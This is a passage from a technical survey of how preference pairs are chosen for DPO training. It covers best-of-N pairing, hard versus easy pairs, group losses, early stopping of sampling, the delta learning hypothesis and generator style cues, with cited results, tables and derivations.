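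For all three models tested, this used less than a third of the computation needed for the full set and performed almost as well. Nearly all of the saving comes from using fewer prompts, as the random selection shows. DOTA's contribution is to avoid the loss in quality, which was 3 to 5 points for Llama. It also still outperformed the other selection methods with a weaker reward model.

The theoretical case for the score is less convincing. The paper argues that frequent updates to the reference model keep DPO's gradient weight close to one half for every pair, so the weight can be ignored. That leaves the gradient of the log-probability gap, but DOTA ranks pairs by the gap itself, and a large gap need not have a large gradient. The score also sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so it tends to favour pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one. Over several rounds,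 this could add to the growth in response length that already affects the loop.

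## Which two of many sampled responses should form a pair?

Developers who sample several responses to a prompt usually pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The gap between the two depends on how many responses, $N$, they sample. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ scores is on average

$$\mu+\sigma N\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

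where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The worst score is on average equally far below the mean.

| Responses sampled | Expected best | Expected worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\mu+1.16\sigma$ | $\mu-1.16\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |
| 16 | $\mu+1.77\sigma$ | $\mu-1.77\sigma$ | $3.5\sigma$ |
| 200 | $\mu+2.75\sigma$ | $\mu-2.75\sigma$ | $5.5\sigma$ |

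Sampling 200 responses instead of 5 takes 40 times as much generation and multiplies the gap by 2.4. A wider gap makes the label more reliable, so the trained model might keep improving slowly as $N$ grows.

### The very worst response is a poor choice

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more responses per prompt does not always help under the usual rule, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. With the usual rule, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

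To find out what was going wrong, they drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those scoring closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. Seven responses can form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on every one. They then repeated some of the runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 responses per prompt, with these win rates:

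| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: near $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

The pattern was the same with 200 responses, where pairing the best response with the worst gave 43.1% and pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 48.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should come from near $\mu-2\sigma$. The table supports a looser rule, because the standard error with 805 questions can be as large as 1.8 points, and within that margin rejected responses anywhere from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean worked about equally well. Results were clearly worse when the rejected response was the very worst one or was almost as good as the chosen response.

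They also tried responses near $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$ as the rejected response and found no real difference from using the worst. This result adds little, because the worst of 200 normally distributed scores averages only $2.75\sigma$ below the mean, so the response closest to $\mu-4\sigma$ will usually be the worst one.

Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which looks like overfitting. One conjecture is that the worst of several hundred responses fails in some obvious way, so the policy can tell it from a good answer by a crude feature and gets little practice at avoiding its own ordinary mistakes. That would explain why the loss fell so easily. It is more plausible than the explanation from Xiao and colleagues, who argue that a very large reward gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. The loss contains the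 policy's log-ratios, not the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with a margin of zero.

In practice, they recommend using the best of all $N$ responses as the chosen one and the worst of five random responses as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, although for normally distributed scores it averages only $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. With this rule, scores generally rose as $N$ increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 100.

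The improvement requires far more sampling. At 200 samples per prompt, UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts need about 12 million responses, instead of 305,000 at five per prompt. The best result with ordinary DPO in the table is 50.7%, against 45.2% for the usual rule with five samples. However, an earlier project had already reached 48.2% with that rule, five samples and the same starting model. For developers who sample between 5 and 16 responses, the worst one falls within the range that worked well, so the usual rule should reduce performance only slightly.

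### Random rejected responses and reward thresholds

Choosing the rejected response at random, as the Tülu 3 developers did, is a simple way to avoid the extreme. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared random choice with the usual rule in *RS-DPO*. After SFT, a Llama 2 7B model wrote 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored them.

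They also tried keeping every pair whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. One prompt could then contribute many pairs or none.

| Pairs used | Number of pairs | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| Every gap above 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| Every gap above 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
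| Every gap above 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The AlpacaEval scores come from 300 questions and an older version of the benchmark that did not correct for length. Their standard errors are about 2.5 points, so best-against-worst's lead over best-against-random could be due to chance. On a second set of prompts, best-against-random scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval and lower on MT-Bench.

Random selection probably explains the weaker MT-Bench scores. When scores are normally distributed, a response drawn at random from the other 15 scores close to $\mu$ on average, which worked well in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. But about one in ten such responses scores above $\mu+\sigma$, where their results were much worse. Deliberately choosing a response near the mean would avoid those pairs.

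Lowering the threshold from 2.20 to 1.73 helped slightly on both benchmarks, but lowering it further had mixed effects. The threshold method still did better on MT-Bench when Khaki and colleagues cut its dataset to an average of one pair per prompt, so having more pairs wasn't its only advantage. The method also changes the mix of prompts, because prompts whose responses vary widely in quality supply most of the pairs.

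### Easy pairs or hard ones?

A developer who already has a large preference dataset can choose which pairs to keep. Two papers from 2025 rank pairs by essentially the same quantity, the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, but keep pairs from opposite ends of the ranking.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, keep the easy pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

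1. Split the dataset randomly in half and train a separate model on each half with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half it was not trained on.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest losses, from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback, they kept half.

A low loss on a pair means a model trained on other pairs ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The order of pairs by loss is fairly stable, since models of different sizes, trained on different subsets, learned to rank the same test pairs correctly in a similar order.

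In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the hardest 10% of pairs, which are those with the smallest implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They calculate the gap with an existing DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B and its SFT checkpoint. The gap can be negative, so pairs that the scoring model would rank opposite to their labels come first.

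Both papers tested UltraFeedback, and Qi and colleagues included the rival method as a baseline. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model and dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Selective DPO | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT, UltraFeedback | 15.1% | – | 27.1% (keeping 50%) | – |
| Llama 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 18.2% | – | 24.9% (keeping 50%) | – |
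| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% (keeping 10%) | 18.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 17.5% (keeping 10%) | 20.6% |

The share of pairs kept is a likelier reason for the disagreement than the labeller or the size of the model, since both papers used UltraFeedback labels from GPT-4 and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few of the easiest pairs also hurts, so the comparison at 10% doesn't test their method as they recommend using it.

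Which models rank the pairs may also matter. Gao and colleagues ranked pairs using copies of the model they were going to train. When 3-billion-parameter models ranked the pairs instead, a 7-billion-parameter model benefited somewhat less. Qi and colleagues found little difference between rankings from three model families, but they tested this by training reward models, not policies.

The evidence for dropping hard pairs is stronger, because the gains were 7 to 12 points. The hardest 10% beat a random 10% on all four datasets, but only by about 1 point, which is less than the standard error of a single score. The full-dataset baseline is also questionable, since a random tenth of the Skywork pairs beat training on all of them. However, part of Selective DPO's improvement may be stylistic. Mistral's uncorrected win rate rose even more, from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge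 that their method tends to favour longer responses.

They attribute the harm from hard pairs to the model's limited capacity. In their tests on a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They argue that wrong labels are not the cause, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. But that test only rules out most of those labels being wrong. If half were wrong, flipping them all would still leave half wrong, whereas dropping the pairs would remove the errors. Hard pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback than in the cleaner 7,000-pair dataset, as we would expect if wrong labels contributed to the harm.

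The theoretical argument for hard pairs is also incomplete. Qi and colleagues point out that DPO's gradient weight is larger when the implicit reward difference is small. But that weight depends on the policy being trained, and at the start of training it is one half for every pair, whatever implicit rewards another model assigns. Their argument also assumes differences of zero or more, while their rule selects the most negative ones first. If the scoring model's rewards contradict more than a tenth of the labels, which is likely, they contradict the label of every selected pair. In some of these pairs the scoring model will be wrong, and those are worth learning from, but in others the label will be wrong.

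A pair should be informative when a reliable labeller finds a wide difference in quality but the policy does not yet favour the better response. When the labeller finds little difference, the label may be close to random. A small implicit reward difference can't distinguish these cases, so a sensible rule might first require a clear reward margin from the labeller and then prefer pairs the policy ranks incorrectly. Neither paper tests this combination.

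### Training on all the responses

Picking one pair discards most of the responses that a developer has already paid to generate and score. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, instead train on two groups: a set $P$ of better responses and a set $M$ of worse ones. The simplest of their losses averages the DPO loss over every pair with one response from each group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all pairs}}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|M|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in M}-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_i)-\hat r(x,y_j)\big).$$

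If a developer picks one pair at random from the groups, that pair's gradient equals the all-pairs gradient on average, but it varies with the pair picked. Averaging over all the pairs removes this noise.

With eight responses in each group there are 64 pairs, but the model needs to process only 16 responses. Ordinary code keeps the intermediate results for all 16 until the update, which quickly exhausts a GPU's memory. Leng and colleagues first calculate every response's implicit reward without storing those results. They use the rewards to calculate each response's weight in the update, then process the weighted responses one at a time. This gives the same gradient but requires an extra pass through the model.

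For the main experiments, 16 outside models supplied candidate responses, and a Skywork reward model sorted them into groups. The scores are averages over benchmarks of reasoning, coding, instruction following and mathematics:

| Model | Before training | One random pair | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
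| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

For the two Olmo models, replacing a random pair with the best and worst responses gave more than half the improvement from using all the pairs. For Gemma, none of the four group losses beat a single random pair. The comparison also gives the group losses more computation, since each step processes 8 or 16 responses per prompt instead of 2. The experiment doesn't show whether using the same computation on single pairs from more prompts would work better.

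Increasing the total responses per prompt from 2 to 8 generally helped Olmo 3 7B, but going to 16 added little. In a separate online test on mathematics, where each group contained the policy's own correct or incorrect solutions, the group losses scored between 46.6 and 47.6, compared with 45.7 for single pairs.

All these scores depend on an added loss term that raises the probability of the better responses, as in Pang and colleagues' iterative method. When Gemma was trained with the all-pairs loss but without this term, its average score was 17.5 at the end of training, well below its starting score, compared with 30.2 with the term and the same settings.

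### Stopping the sampling early

Sampling the same number of responses to every prompt wastes computation when the responses are alike. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stops sampling once another response is unlikely to improve the best score enough to justify the extra computation.

Suppose the scores are normal with a known mean and standard deviation, and the best so far is $z$ standard deviations above the mean. One more response would raise the best score by an average of

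$$\sigma\big[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))\big].$$

Suppose $\sigma=2$ and another response is worth sampling only if it is expected to raise the best score by more than 0.1. If the best score so far is $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, the expected gain is 0.12, so sampling should continue. At $1.77\sigma$ the expected gain is only 0.03, so sampling should stop. BEACON has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the responses sampled so far. It starts with three responses, updates its estimates after each new one, and allows for both the uncertainty in those estimates and the number of samples still available.

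When BEACON was used only to find a good answer to competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.5 samples per problem and got 54.0% right. Always taking 32 samples and choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 55.2%.

Wan and colleagues also used the rule to build pairs for seven rounds of DPO on mathematics problems. Accuracy was similar to that of runs that always sampled 16 responses, and the average number of samples fell over the rounds. However, the BEACON runs adjusted each reward according to whether the final answer was correct, while the 16-sample runs used the unadjusted reward. Better labels could have made up for some accuracy lost by sampling less.

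The stopping rule depends only on the best response, and the rejected one is whichever has the lowest score when sampling stops. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a major drawback, because the worst of a few responses worked better as the rejected response than the worst of hundreds.

### Revising a response, and choosing what to label

A developer can also create the second response from the first. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) introduces CLAIR, in which the model to be trained writes a response and a stronger model revises it, changing as little as possible while improving its clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. Because the two differ so little, it should be clearer what the model is meant to learn. Two independent answers about Paris might differ in tone,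 length and every place they mention, while a revision might only replace the advice to visit the countryside.

CLAIR's pairs had a Jaccard similarity of 43%, the highest among the datasets the paper compared. This is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so if each response used 100 different words, they would share about 60. Even a "minimal" revision therefore changes many of the words. The figure doesn't measure how much a model learns from the pairs, and very similar pairs risk likelihood displacement. The method also relies on the reviser to improve the response, since no judge compares the two versions. Because the reviser is a stronger model, its wording makes the chosen response less on-policy.

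When labels are expensive, a developer may use active selection, which means choosing which pairs to label before knowing which response is better. Reward margins are little help if obtaining the scores is the main cost, but the policy's own probabilities for the two responses are available without a label. DOTA's selection of prompts is a related case, though its labels came from a reward model. With human annotators, a rule that selects the closest pairs will also select many on which people disagree, and those need several labels each before they are worth training on.

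## Must the preferred response be good, or only better than the other?

Pairing the best of many samples with a much worse one makes the chosen response good and the quality gap wide. Developers would benefit from knowing which of these improves the trained model. If the chosen response has to be good, they need a strong generator or many samples, but if it only has to be better than the rejected one, two small models could supply the data with very little compute.

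Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses adds little. Geng, Ivison and colleagues, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this gap can be enough to improve a policy that already writes better responses than either response in the pair. Both groups trained the same SFT model, Tülu 3 8B, so the choice of policy can't explain the disagreement.

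### The policy DPO converges to

For a single prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response in a pair is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the rejected one is. Suppose the two are drawn independently. Then among the pairs that compare response $a$ with response $b$, the share in which $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}\right).$$

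DPO predicts this share as $\sigma(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))$, and its loss is lowest when the prediction is right for every two responses. The implicit reward must therefore equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Since the implicit reward is also $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, solving for the policy gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

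Pan and colleagues reach the same formula by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Their derivation doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it does require the chosen and rejected responses to be independent. This holds if one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. It fails if a judge picks the better of two responses, because whether each response is chosen then depends on the other.

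A prompt with only two possible responses, one good and one bad, shows what the formula implies. The table gives the probability of the good response, with $\beta=1$:

| Reference model | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

When the rejected responses match the reference model, the rejected and reference probabilities cancel and the policy copies the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. But if the rejected responses are good only 40% of the time, DPO multiplies the good response's probability by 0.6/0.4 and the bad one's by 0.4/0.6. After rescaling, the policy gives the good response a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.6 in the chosen data.

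A policy that starts at 0.7 is already better than both sources, and it still improves to 0.84. SFT on the same chosen responses would lower it to 0.6. So Pan and colleagues' formula allows what Geng and colleagues claim. The limit also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and even the policy in the first row ends at 0.98, although real training usually stops well before the optimum.

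### Changing one side at a time

To test their view, Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and had a Skywork reward model rank them from best to worst. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public set of conversations, and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. Training on different combinations gave these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs:

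| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

Replacing the chosen response changed the results much more than replacing the rejected one, which made little difference. This alone doesn't settle whether the chosen response must be good or only better than the other, because improving it also widens its gap from the worst response. Comparing pairs from neighbouring ranks partly avoids this problem. On UltraFeedback, pairs of best against high gave 33.6%, while pairs of low against worst gave only 25.8%.

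Six more datasets, all built from UltraFeedback, separate quality from the gap more carefully. The scores come from the same reward model, and less negative scores are better:

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

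Improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points with the gap held near 3.5, and 7.1 points with it held near 1.4. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The changes in reward were of similar size in the two tests, so this is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more than the gap within the range tested. The evidence is weaker for gaps close to zero, since even the narrowest averaged 1.34. The effects were smaller on other benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, improving the chosen responses added 1.4 to 3.0 points, and widening the gap made almost no difference.

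### When the policy writes the rejected responses

Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, the gradient weight is close to one half for every pair, so the update is roughly half of $\beta$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

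The second term is zero if $y_l$ comes from the current policy, because

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Only the SFT update on the chosen responses remains. The next term in the approximation is a small penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. Self-play fine-tuning builds its pairs this way, which explains why it behaves so much like imitation.

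The two methods did give similar results in the experiment. With UltraFeedback's best responses as the chosen ones, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and further SFT reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. On-policy rejected responses therefore can't make up for poor chosen ones in this setting. If the policy is already better than the chosen responses, this form of DPO should make it worse, as in the last row of the two-response example.

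Adding a small share of on-policy data to a fixed dataset gave a similar result. Pan and colleagues generated rejected responses from the policy and mixed them into UltraFeedback pairs:

| Average score of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| −4.18 | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

The same addition raised the score by nearly five points when the chosen responses were good and by less than two when they were poor. GSM8K scores also rose slightly, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points with the better chosen responses. The gain doesn't contradict the proof, because the cancellation requires random samples from the current policy, and the researchers selected these responses by rejection sampling.

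### Learning from two weak models

Geng and colleagues started with a feature they could count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it on responses with two or three headings, fewer than it already wrote:

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
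| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO pushed it far past them, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The formula for the optimal policy can't predict this, because no response in the data had anything like 81 headings. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO gives no signal to raise the probability of a response missing from the data, but their proof treats each response separately. A real network generalised the preference for more headings to new responses, and nothing in the pairs limited how many it should use.

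The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues took the 271,000 or so prompts behind Tülu 3's preference mixture, had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, and used no judge. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
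| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own mixture | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched Tülu 3's, which used models with 70 billion parameters or more and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Generating the new responses took about 6% as much computation. The size rule agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing its labels with GPT-4o's lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9. Training on the same Qwen pairs also raised OLMo 2 7B's score from 50.0 to 55.0, while its original preference data raised it to 54.8.

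Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" is a little misleading, though. Its average score is close to the policy's, but it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, while the policy scored 31.2 before training, so the policy could have gained some of its 11 points there by imitation. IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, gives better evidence that a policy can improve by training on a weaker model's responses. Qwen scored 64.0 on it, and the policy still rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

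A cleaner test trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its own answers as the chosen responses and those of Llama 3.2 3B as the rejected ones, so the chosen responses couldn't be better than what the policy already writes. DPO raised the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The quality gap between responses can therefore help on its own, but the gain in this test was only 0.4 points.

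### How wide a gap, and how good a response?

Geng and colleagues then paired Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained policy's average rose with the gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The gaps for Tülu 3's dataset and for the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B were both beyond that point, which may be why the two datasets did equally well.

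The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, but only until the model that wrote them was about as good as the policy. Stronger models added little beyond that. Pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the policy, gave smaller gains than expected from the gap between their chosen and rejected responses.

This partly resolves the disagreement. Both groups find that quality matters when the chosen responses are poor and that a wider gap eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues may have tested mostly gaps that were already wide enough, with some chosen responses well below the policy's level. This explanation is hard to check because one group measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o.

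They still disagree about whether a policy can end up much better than its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this. But in Geng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 3B scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and the policy trained on its responses scored 36.1, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got from their best UltraFeedback pairs. Geng and colleagues used more than six times as many prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strict limit.

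Two of the 21 combinations made the policy worse than it was before DPO. Both used Qwen 72B for the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model for the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses were both much better than anything the policy would write, and both became less probable during training, a case of likelihood displacement. According to the formula, if the chosen responses are good 90% of the time and the rejected ones 80%, a policy that starts at 50% should still rise to 69% at $\beta=1$. The harm must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the path training takes or its effect on responses outside the data.

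### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Each classifier is a list of weights, $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between those weights and the ideal ones, $\theta^*$. A "student" learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a worse one, $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

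$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The better teacher is closer to $\theta^*$ by assumption, so this difference always has a positive component along $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a high-dimensional space, those mistakes are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so they seldom make the student's errors worse.

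A student that is 80% accurate can improve by learning from the difference between two weaker teachers, one 70% accurate and the other 60%. The cosines of their angles to $\theta^*$ are 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers, so the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.28 in the direction of $\theta^*$. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

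The improvement can be tiny, however. If the mistakes of all three models are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2%, and training for too long would lower it towards 57%. If the two teachers make their mistakes in the same direction, most of those mistakes cancel in the difference between them, and the student could reach about 87%. This is only a toy model, but it suggests why stopping early matters, and it may be a reason to take both responses from the same model family.

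### Reasoning tasks

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended these tests to models that write out long reasoning. They trained Nemotron 8B on mathematics problems, taking chosen responses from the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called s1 and rejected ones from the 3-billion-parameter version, without checking the answers. DPO on these pairs worked about as well as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron worse.

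Using stronger models to generate the chosen responses barely changed the results on mathematics but steadily improved those on science and coding, which the training data did not cover. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. But because they kept the same rejected model, the chosen responses improved as the gap widened, so Pan and colleagues' explanation would fit equally well.

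Another of their experiments doesn't fit either view well. Nemotron 4B generated all the responses, and the researchers built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct answers were preferred to incorrect ones. It also rose to at least 71.9% with every other combination, including incorrect answers preferred to correct ones. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from DPO on this kind of text, regardless of which response is labelled as preferred. Most of the incorrect solutions probably didn't contain better reasoning than the correct ones, though some may have.

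### What a single pair of generators also teaches

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can learn to tell the two models apart instead of learning what makes a response good. Curci and colleagues give a formula for how easy this is. Suppose that a style feature, such as bold text, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does, picks the chosen response with accuracy

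$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, someone could pick out the chosen response 75% of the time from bold text alone. More data from the same two models won't change that. Cues can also be stronger within a subject than they are on average. If the larger model uses more bold text than the smaller one in mathematics and less in coding, the differences may cancel out in the average, but a policy can still learn a different rule for each subject.

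When many models generate the responses, a model that often uses bold text will write the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. The differences $p_c-p_r$ then partly cancel across the dataset, and they cancel completely if the feature is unrelated to quality.

To test this, Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B and generated new responses with five pairs of models. Training on responses from a single pair changed the SFT model's average score by between −0.88 and +0.67 points, while the original judged responses raised it by 4.80. The single-pair data also did worse on average than the original data for the four other models on which they tried all five pairs.

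The responses did contain style cues that a policy could learn. Qwen3 4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3 0.6B 82% of the time. A simple classifier using only 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance. During training, policies also learned to rank the single-pair data correctly far more often than the original data, with no matching gain on benchmarks.

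That doesn't prove that style caused the poor results. A large difference in real quality would also make pairs easy to rank, and the researchers did not train on data with the style cues removed. OLMo 2 1B's poor results have another possible cause. All three pairs that lowered its average took their rejected responses from models that were better than the policy at GSM8K, so DPO may have been lowering the probability of responses the policy should have learned from, as with Qwen 72B over 32B. But Qwen2 1.5B gained most from one of those pairs, so this can't be the full explanation either.

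Adding generators without a judge helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, drew the two responses from different tiers, and marked the one from the higher tier as chosen:

| Model trained | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
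| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The remedy may only partly work, because the top tier's responses were always chosen and the bottom tier's were always rejected. Only the three models in the middle tier supplied both chosen and rejected responses, so a policy could still learn to recognise many of the generators. Using a judge to pick the preferred response avoids this, because a weaker model's response can be chosen when it is better.

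It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success with single pairs. They trained larger SFT models and used different generators, and neither group tried the other's exact setup. Curci and colleagues also found that single-pair data needed much lower learning rates, and that higher rates could leave the policy worse than before DPO.

### How Olmo 3 combined the two kinds of pair

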